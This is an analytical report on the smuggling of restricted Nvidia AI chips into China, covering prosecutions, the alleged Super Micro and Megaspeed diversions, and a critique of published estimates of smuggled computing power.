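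More cases have followed the same pattern. In a second indictment in March 2026, prosecutors accused two US citizens and a Hong Kong national of planning to send servers to China through a company in Thailand (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). An indictment unsealed on 8 December accuses a Chinese executive of diverting servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a large Singapore buyer of Nvidia hardware (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)).

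Prison sentences may fall far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). A sentence that short is a mild deterrent if a single deal can bring in millions of dollars.

Criminal cases also give a lopsided picture of the trade. American agents can arrest people in Tampa or Los Angeles much more easily than in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, so schemes with a member in the United States are more likely to end up in court. A broker who buys servers from a distributor in Asia and never enters the United States may leave no American court record.

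### Traces in trade and purchasing records

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public and commercial records for smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one server in the EarthMade case.

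The $510 million in the Super Micro case is 38 times the combined value of all 50 shipments, and the alleged diversion took only a few weeks. C4ADS counted a shipment only if the records it had explicitly mentioned the chips, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. This kind of search would probably miss unmarked boxes and chips declared as generic parts. It finds smugglers who were careless or who did not expect anyone in the transit country to object.

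C4ADS also read Chinese purchasing contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* notes that the chips were often part of large orders covering many products and often came from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

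These contracts are good evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling, because a reseller could have imported an A100 legally before October 2022, or an A800 before the October 2023 ban. Two of C4ADS's four example purchases do not name an AI chip. One is for networking and storage equipment and a Huawei server, and the other is for a "facial recognition server". A third, from Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender when C4ADS found it.

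The buyers, several of them public institutions, openly published the contracts for these purchases in China despite American export rules. Under an international agreement, inspectors could use such contracts to look for undeclared chips. But the Chinese government could stop publishing them if it wanted to keep a stockpile secret.

### The resale market in China

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they received dozens of high-end chips a month. The newspaper also interviewed a Chinese student in Singapore who was paid $100 per chip to carry six home in his luggage. A courier like him can supply a small laboratory, but moving 10,000 chips would take more than 1,600 such trips.

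A month later the New York Times described larger deals. Representatives of 11 companies told the paper they had sold or transported banned chips. One businessman showed reporters messages about a $103 million delivery of servers from Hong Kong to the mainland, containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. That comes to about $50,000 a chip. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same month on eight smuggling networks and deals worth more than $100 million.

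Most of this evidence comes from dealers' own claims. They had reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and some advertisements were probably scams. The messages and photographs in the New York Times's report are better evidence, and the later indictments make deals of this size much more plausible.

By 2025 the market had shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That July, the Financial Times reported that dealers had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China over about three months. It based its report on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The B200 was the most popular chip. A ready-to-use set of eight cost between 3 million and 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000), about 50% more than in the United States.

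On a server that costs around $325,000 in the United States, the 50% premium leaves some $160,000 for the broker, the shell company, the forwarder and the dealer to share. A premium of only 50% also suggests that the controls were more a nuisance than a barrier for buyers with money, since a truly scarce product would have cost several times the American price.

The price had been above 4 million yuan in May and fell as supplies grew. The alleged $510 million of Super Micro servers left for China at about that time and might account for much of the $1 billion, though no public evidence connects those servers to the dealers the Financial Times interviewed. Adding the two figures to estimate the total could count the same chips twice.

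### Nvidia's position

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He said the company's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. Prosecutors allege that more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers had gone to China in the few weeks before he spoke.

A system's weight would hinder a student with a suitcase, but it is no great obstacle to a company that uses forklifts and a commercial shipping firm. The Super Micro case also mostly concerns smaller servers. Newspaper reports from 2024 already made Huang's statement doubtful when he made it. Nvidia could reply that anonymous dealers' claims were not proof, but Hsu has since admitted in court to smuggling Nvidia's chips, and Sun to conspiring to do so.

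Nvidia has made more limited claims as smuggling cases have become public. After the Financial Times report, it said that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" because it provides service and support only to authorised customers. In December 2025, after the Hao Global pleas became public, it told CNBC that it would work with the government and its customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling". In March 2026, it told CRN that its checks worked well because the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

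Even if true, that last statement may reveal little about diversion. Smugglers generally approach server makers and distributors, or their customers, rather than Nvidia. In the Super Micro case, the chips would have passed through Nvidia's checks as an ordinary sale to one of its largest partners. According to Ron Patel, Nvidia has repeatedly said it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If so, the company would have had little evidence of diversion in May 2025 whether or not diversion was happening.

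In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

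## Diversion by cloud providers and data centre operators

Company-1, the customer in the Super Micro case, allegedly needed false leases to explain where it would put its servers. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power over a network, has less need to explain large orders because buying thousands of chips is its normal business. It may have real data centres and customers, and a good reason to order more chips every quarter. If it installed two of every three servers and sent the third to China, most of what it told the seller would still be true.

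Outsiders also find it hard to tell how many chips a provider has installed. Data centres keep visitors out for security, and customers see only the machines they rent. A provider may lease space from several landlords, none of whom knows what the others are housing. It also has ordinary reasons to move equipment, such as repairs, upgrades and delays in getting electricity to a new building. If an inspector finds too few servers at one site, the provider may say the rest are at another, and often that will be true. The servers on site work, so they make better cover than Company-1's alleged dummy servers.

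### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with chips in Malaysian data centres. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. Press investigations cited by C4ADS describe it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

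Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia visited the company's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves at least 50,000 chips, or 37% of the total, that Nvidia did not catalogue. At the average import price of about $34,000 per chip, they would be worth $1.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of them were B200s, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

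Nvidia says the chips were in storage. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not give a number. A company growing this fast could easily have had thousands of servers waiting for space and power. But at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle would cost their owner $2.4 million a day in lost revenue, so a delay of a few weeks is easier to believe than one of a year.

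Some of the chips may also have arrived after Nvidia made its count. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Blackwell model, in November 2025 alone, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the 136,000 includes these chips and they arrived after the count, the gap falls to about 32,500.

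The two totals may not measure quite the same thing. Customs forms can list chips, boards, servers or whole racks, and a mistake in converting these into a number of chips could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Megaspeed could also have sold or moved some servers to another operator outside China before Nvidia inspected its machines.

The remaining possibility is that Megaspeed, or someone working with it, sent chips to China. An ordinary freight forwarder could move 50,000 chips over a year or two. They would fill about 700 racks of 72 chips each and, at nearly two tons a rack, weigh some 1,400 tons. The explanations could also each be partly true, with some chips in a warehouse, some still on their way and some in China.

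### How far to trust Nvidia's count

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But according to Stanciuc, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. The operators might not have known which of their tenants' machines belonged to Megaspeed, but if they were right, the figure of 86,000 could be too high.

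Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of Megaspeed's purchases through Nvidia's hardware partners that was 50,000 chips too low. That may explain how Nvidia could report that nothing was missing, because inspectors could find every chip on an incomplete sales list and still miss 50,000. The two gaps may be the same size by coincidence, but anyone checking a provider's stock needs a complete list of purchases before the first site visit.

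Nvidia also had reasons to want its check of Megaspeed to find nothing wrong. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned on 12 November 2026, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later after President Trump intervened. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. In early December, Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but would "get to the bottom" of the matter, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

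Nvidia's accounts of when it stopped supplying Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. It says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Yet in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told no. That month Megaspeed imported the 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million. They could have come from a server maker or dealer that already had them, in which case Nvidia kept to its own ban but could not enforce it further down the supply chain. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

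BIS staff and Singapore law enforcement also visited Megaspeed in June 2025, checked how it was using its hardware and interviewed Alice Huang, according to a Taiwanese news report by 黃, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments described the visit in a joint statement in November 2026 but gave no number or value for any diverted chips. Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to carry out a full inventory, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The inventory could show how many chips the company has now, but it would reveal chips that left in 2025 only if the lawyers compared their count with every purchase.

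### Who owns and runs Megaspeed

Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. Swiftdata was set up in October 2023, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both firms. C4ADS looked further up the ownership chain and concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners may have ties to China. Chinese ownership would not prove diversion, but it matters for judging what Megaspeed might do if the Chinese government asked it for chips.

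The company's accounts don't make clear who paid for the hardware. Megaspeed's assets rose by almost $3 billion in 2024, but its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investments that year. Megaspeed could have acquired servers without paying cash up front, for example by leasing them or buying on credit. Someone else may also have put up the money, as US prosecutors now allege for some purchases.

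Alice Huang's role is also disputed. According to media reports cited by AsiaOne, she left the post of managing director in November 2023, after eight months. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has had no role since, and it denies breaking export rules (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). She previously worked at Hexi Investment, a Shanghai private equity firm that expanded from games companies into data centres and overseas computing power (Zhou, 2026, *Alice Huang's Rise*).

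Police and customs in Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore gave her a warning and barred her from returning. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the investigation into Megaspeed and six people continues.

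US officials believe that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Stanciuc. China denies this, and neither the US nor the Singapore government has publicly confirmed it. If it were true, the case would look more like a Chinese state operation than like the broker-run schemes in most indictments. The public evidence so far fits a commercial scheme as well as it fits a state operation.

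The case also shows how responsibility for policing a cloud provider can be split between several governments. Megaspeed is a Singapore company, its servers went to Malaysia, and the rules it allegedly broke are American. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains, but it can prosecute people who lie to a seller or to customs. Singapore's police asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and received little help, according to Koh.

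The US investigation moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The November 2025 shipment of GB300s came more than ten months after the investigation began.

### The indictment of Shuwei Shao

On 8 December 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed new charges in the Super Micro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. Shao owns several companies, and prosecutors say one of them makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that he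 faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. Shao and Chang are fugitives.

Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, and helped arrange their shipment to China. One of those customers was allegedly a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide the real buyers. The Justice Department says Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while also helping to divert chips (quoted in Shalev, 2026, *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China*). Megaspeed is not among the three defendants and has said it runs a lawful business.

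According to the indictment, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun, the broker who has since pleaded guilty, allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted him that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in July, a month after Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed, he urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

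If this is true, even a real cloud provider needed a front company once a seller became suspicious. At eight chips to a server, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips, but a Japanese company would have been the buyer on paper. Those chips might therefore never appear in records of Megaspeed's imports, and may not be among the missing 50,000. The indictment makes diversion a more likely explanation for some of the gap, but even if Shao is convicted, the trial might not establish where the 50,000 chips went.

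Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reports that Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips installed at a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, and traced one GB300 rack back to the server maker Gigabyte Technology. This is good evidence that at least one such rack reached China. But a rack normally holds only 72 chips, and this one could have come through Gigabyte without passing through Megaspeed.

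### Aperia and the size of the route

Aperia, another Singapore cloud company, is a smaller and less well documented case. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions puts it at about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. The list's entry for Li Ming, a separate case, gives about 5,600 H100s and $140 million. Both entries work out to $25,000 per chip, so the chip counts are probably sums of money divided by an assumed price. At the roughly $35,000 per chip that EarthMade's servers cost, $250 million would have bought about 7,100 chips.

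One simulation gives a median estimate of 18,000 chips diverted through cloud providers each year, with a 95% interval of 1,600 to 200,000. The top of the interval is about eleven times the median and the bottom is about one-eleventh of it, a lopsided shape that simulations tend to produce when they multiply several uncertain numbers. Here, those might be the number of dishonest providers, the chips each one buys and the share each one sends on. Without knowing the actual inputs, readers cannot treat the median as independent evidence of how many chips providers have diverted.

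The known cases fit within the interval but do little to narrow it. If Megaspeed's whole gap and all of Aperia's alleged chips went to China over 2024 and 2025, the average was 30,000 chips a year. If Megaspeed's gap reflects only storage and bad records, Aperia's chips alone would average 5,000 a year. Nobody has publicly reconciled Megaspeed's stock with its purchases.

### Renting chips without moving them

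A provider can also serve Chinese customers remotely while its chips stay in Malaysia. No chips are missing in that case, and an honest provider could show an inspector every server. US law generally allowed this until November 2026, as long as the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. BIS now requires a licence for most larger rentals to Chinese companies.

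Congress has also been working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would write remote access into the export-control statute and give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS went ahead with its own rule in November. A rule is quicker to make than a law but easier for a later administration to withdraw.

The scale of Chinese renting is hard to measure because providers rarely publish customer lists. Megaspeed's accounts give a rough idea of how much one company can rent out. At $2 an hour, a chip in use all year earns about $17,500, so revenue of $294 million would correspond to about 17,000 chips. Megaspeed was still installing hardware during 2024, so it may have had more chips than that in use by December. Some of its customers may not have been Chinese.

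If ByteDance and Tencent bought all the H200s that their US licences allowed, they would have the computing power of 200,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the H20s that China imported. Most of the chips would have to stay outside mainland China. The companies' plans involve buying chips rather than renting them, but still show that large Chinese firms are willing to do much of their computing abroad. Tighter rules on renting could therefore push some customers towards diverted chips.

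### Which kind of supply a state can keep secret

A company that needs computing power is often better off renting it than buying smuggled chips, because renting avoids the smugglers' premium and leaves repairs to someone else. A state that wants a secret supply has other factors to consider.

| | Rented chips abroad | Diverted chips at home |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access | The owner, or a government with power over the owner | Mainly the state that has them |
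| Records of use | The owner can log customers, payments, hours and numbers of chips | Only those the state and its firms choose to keep |
| Records of the chips | The owner's books and the host country's import data | Sales records that end at a false user or address |
| US law in December 2026 | Licence needed above a threshold | Illegal without a licence |
| What remains after discovery | Models and data already copied home | The chips as well as the models |

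A state could make its rentals harder to notice by using front companies and splitting the work among several providers. The providers would still see that someone was using the chips, even if they did not know who it was or what the work was for. Large training runs are especially hard to split because they need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so one provider would probably see a single customer using a large block of chips for weeks.

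Logs help only if someone reads them in time. A large training run may take only a few weeks, whereas the Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed after opening an investigation into the company. A state that needed one secret model could finish training it and copy it home before anyone cut off its access. Renting is a much poorer choice for a state that wants to run models for years.

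An owner loyal to the state renting its chips could keep false logs, ignore requests to cut off a customer, and ship the servers to China later if foreign governments were about to act. Until then, an inspector would find all the chips in Malaysia with their declared owner.

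## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so every published total is an estimate. Epoch AI produced the most detailed one in April 2026. Its median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide because the calculation depends on a few numbers that analysts have to guess.

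### Scaling up cases or counting sellers

One way to estimate how many chips have been smuggled is to add up the chips in known cases and divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that investigators or journalists discover. If they have found 1,000 chips and the detection rate is 20%, smugglers moved 5,000. The main weakness of this method is the detection rate, which nobody can measure without already knowing the total.

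The other way is to estimate how many dealers there are in China and how many chips each one sells in a year, then multiply the two. Fifty dealers selling 400 chips each would give an estimate of 20,000 chips a year. Dealers have to advertise, so reporters can find some of them, but few will share their sales records.

In both cases, analysts give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the middle 90% of results make up the 90% interval. If the ranges are sensible, the simulation shows how uncertain the total is, but it can't test the ranges themselves.

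### From hundreds of chips to 140,000

Early forecasts were low. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expected hundreds of restricted chips to reach China that year. They estimated that if smugglers tried to work on a large scale in 2025 and governments took no new countermeasures, they could bring in 5,500 chips that year, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. Later the same month, Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS, gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

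Newspapers had found dealers in smuggled chips by the time Grunewald and Fist (2025) returned to the subject in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Their median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, eleven times the midpoint of their earlier forecast. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

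Most of that estimate comes from counting sellers. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70, and the pair's search of Chinese websites turned up a similar number. They used a range of 38 to 150 because some sellers may have had no chips or run several online shops, while others may not have advertised. They assumed that the average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric mean of each range (the square root of its two ends multiplied together) is about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives 117,000 chips a year. Using the low end of both ranges gives fewer than 8,000 a year, and using the high end gives 1.8 million.

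The volume per seller affects the estimate much more than the number of sellers does, and there is less evidence for it. News reports suggested that sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year, which would mean 15,000 chips for 75 sellers. Grunewald and Fist used a higher figure because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report on DeepSeek and Huawei, gave Congress testimony that supports a higher figure. He said that each of the eight smuggling networks interviewed by The Information had shown proof of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, that is at least 2,000 chips per network, so the eight together would have moved at least 16,000.

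Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second route, in which between one and ten cloud providers each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. They estimated a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route alongside the dealers in 2024. If the allegations against Megaspeed and Aperia are true, that estimate was probably too low.

As a check, Grunewald and Fist looked at online advertisements. They found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these out gives 98,400 chips. The listings show that a market exists, but they are weak support for the model. Only some sellers on one of the three websites gave a quantity, and Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings were probably fake, and two dealers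 can advertise the same servers if both hope to get them from the same supplier. Big sales are also unlikely to appear on a public forum.

### Epoch AI's list of cases

Epoch AI used both methods. For the first, it added up the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts it knew had failed. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
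|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| All others | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. The other cases, including most of the court cases and that of the student with six chips in his luggage, make up the rest.

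Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25%, and its text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. The choice makes an enormous difference:

| Detection rate | Total if 100,000 H100-equivalents are known | Total if 282,000 are known |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 | 1,128,000 |
| 80% | 125,000 | 352,500 |

If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, a 25% detection rate implies a total of 400,000. Lowering the rate to 10% adds 600,000 to that total, while raising it to 80% subtracts only 275,000. Uncertainty about the detection rate therefore extends the range of estimates much further upwards than downwards, and all the published intervals are skewed in the same way.

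The 1.13 million in the last column is about twice Epoch AI's own median for this method, 530,000, because Epoch AI discounts the cases before dividing. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then takes off a further 20% or so for inaccurate reporting. A rough version of the sum, using the midpoint of each range, goes like this:

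- Super Micro counts for 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed for 55,000 and the other cases for 30,000, or 191,000 in all.
- Taking off 20% leaves 153,000.
- Dividing by 25% gives about 610,000.

The actual model gives an even lower figure, presumably because it also discounts the smaller cases. Working backwards from 530,000 implies that the discounted list totals about 130,000, less than half of the original 282,000.

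Epoch AI thinks it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 chips, since some smuggling must have gone unnoticed. The case-based half of its model doesn't support that much confidence. Its 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, which leaves a fair chance that smugglers moved fewer chips than the list of allegations suggests. This could be true if Megaspeed's chips really were in a warehouse and investigators had already found most of the rest.

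### The sellers' side and the combined figure

For its second method, Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for 2024, which were 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. It widened the range for sellers to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also raised the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when China could not buy the H20, to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era. The Financial Times had reported that this company sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

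Epoch AI's simulation gave each seller an individual volume and added a shared shock that moved the whole market up or down. Applying one randomly drawn average volume to every seller would have made the range of totals too wide, while drawing each seller's volume separately with no shared shock would have made it too narrow, because large and small sellers would cancel out. Finally, Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom a reporter could in principle find, and scaled up the total to include the rest. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

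It then combined the two methods, giving more weight to the cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other method's 700,000 than to the 530,000 from the cases, although the weighting might suggest the opposite.

This happens because Epoch AI averaged individual draws from the two simulations instead of averaging their medians. Suppose each method had only three possible results, all equally likely: 300,000, 600,000 and 1.2 million. Both medians are 600,000. Pairing every result from one method with every result from the other makes nine combinations, with these averages:

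| | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300,000** | 300,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 |
| **600,000** | 450,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| **1,200,000** | 750,000 | 900,000 | 1,200,000 |

Four of the nine results are below 750,000 and three are above it, so the median is now 750,000, although neither method had a median above 600,000. This happens because a high draw raises an average by more than a low draw lowers it. The chances of the highest and lowest results have also each fallen from one in three to one in nine, so the range looks narrower.

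Epoch AI acknowledges both effects. The narrowing is harder to justify than the higher median, because it makes sense only if the two methods have unrelated errors. The methods share several cases and rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If reporters exaggerated the trade, both estimates are probably too high, and averaging them won't correct that. An alternative would be to pick one of the two methods at random for each draw. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would stay about as wide as those of the separate methods. Under that approach, the estimate of 660,000 is still reasonable, but the lower limit of 290,000 looks too high.

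### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI based its 25% figure partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles financial fraud more than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find years of earlier shipments in old invoices.

The detection rate for smuggled chips can be much higher than the share that customs officers seize. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officials stopped a shipment of AI servers falsely declared as electrical components. At about $35,000 a chip, the servers would have held some 350 chips. In the Super Micro case, investigators working largely from records and messages uncovered an alleged $2.5 billion in server purchases after the servers had gone.

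Even so, tax evasion is a doubtful model for chip smuggling. A tax authority can estimate roughly how much its ordinary checks miss by auditing a random sample of returns, but nobody has done this for servers sold in Southeast Asia. Detection rates for fraud may also measure the share of offenders caught, whereas this calculation needs the share of smuggled chips found. If large schemes are easier to notice, investigators could have missed most smugglers and still found most of the chips. However, American investigators have little access to China, and the best-organised schemes may have gone undetected.

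The published range is also inconsistent. The main text of the Epoch AI report gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the footnote's range. The median of a lognormal, a lopsided distribution common in these models, is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. That is 24.5% for 10% to 60%, and 28% for 10% to 80%. The difference hardly affects the median total but affects the low end. Dividing the 130,000 H100-equivalents left after discounts by 60% gives 217,000, while dividing by 80% gives 163,000.

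### Unproven and overlapping cases

Dividing the number of chips in the list by a detection rate of 25% multiplies any error in that number by four. If the list includes 10,000 chips that never went to China, or counts 10,000 chips twice because they appear in two cases under different names, the resulting estimate is 40,000 too high.

When Epoch AI compiled the list, courts had ruled on very little of it. A plea deal supported the entry for Hao Global's 1,776 chips, but those are about 1% of the total. Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 has since strengthened the Super Micro entry, the most important one. A plea to conspiracy doesn't establish how many servers reached China, though, and the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say went there is only a fifth of the sum on the list. In its discount for Super Micro, Epoch AI assumes that at least half of that sum went to China, based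 on the indictment's allegation that Company-1 could not have stored or used most of what it ordered.

Some of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in mid-2025 may have come from the alleged Super Micro diversion, but Epoch AI says it can't tell how many. To avoid adding the two together, its model uses the indictment to estimate how many chips were diverted and the newspaper report to estimate how many were resold. Both estimates are supposed to measure the same chips, so any overlap doesn't inflate the total. But overlap does make agreement between the two estimates weaker confirmation than it appears.

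### How the estimates compare

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, with a 90% interval from 176,000 to 565,000. It adds 140,000 for 2024, taken from CNAS, to make about 452,000. Epoch AI converted all three models into the same units:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
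|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's total for the two years is about 25% higher than the others in number of chips and almost 50% higher in computing power. Much of the disagreement is over which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024, and assumes that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. The Financial Times report and the Super Micro indictment support the Blackwell assumption. ChinaTalk counts all 140,000 chips from 2024 as H100s, while the CNAS model includes many A100s. Using the converted CNAS figure for that year would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

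The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to the CNAS one, and Epoch AI says the CNAS work strongly inspired the resale half of its model. If dealers typically sell far fewer chips than Grunewald and Fist assumed, all three estimates are too high.

Estimates can also change quickly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, in response to the Super Micro indictment.

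A companion ChinaTalk article estimated China's total computing power from how much Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both articles arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement supports the total more than it supports the smuggling estimate, which makes up only 16% of it. The total also includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms use remotely, a number ChinaTalk calls "the mother of all uncertainties". The smuggling estimate could be wrong by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents without causing a noticeable mismatch between the two totals.

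### A third of China's supply and 3% of the world's

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly a third of China's computing power. China imported legally or made the rest, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's supply at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The median share falls to 23% if ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100-equivalents is included.

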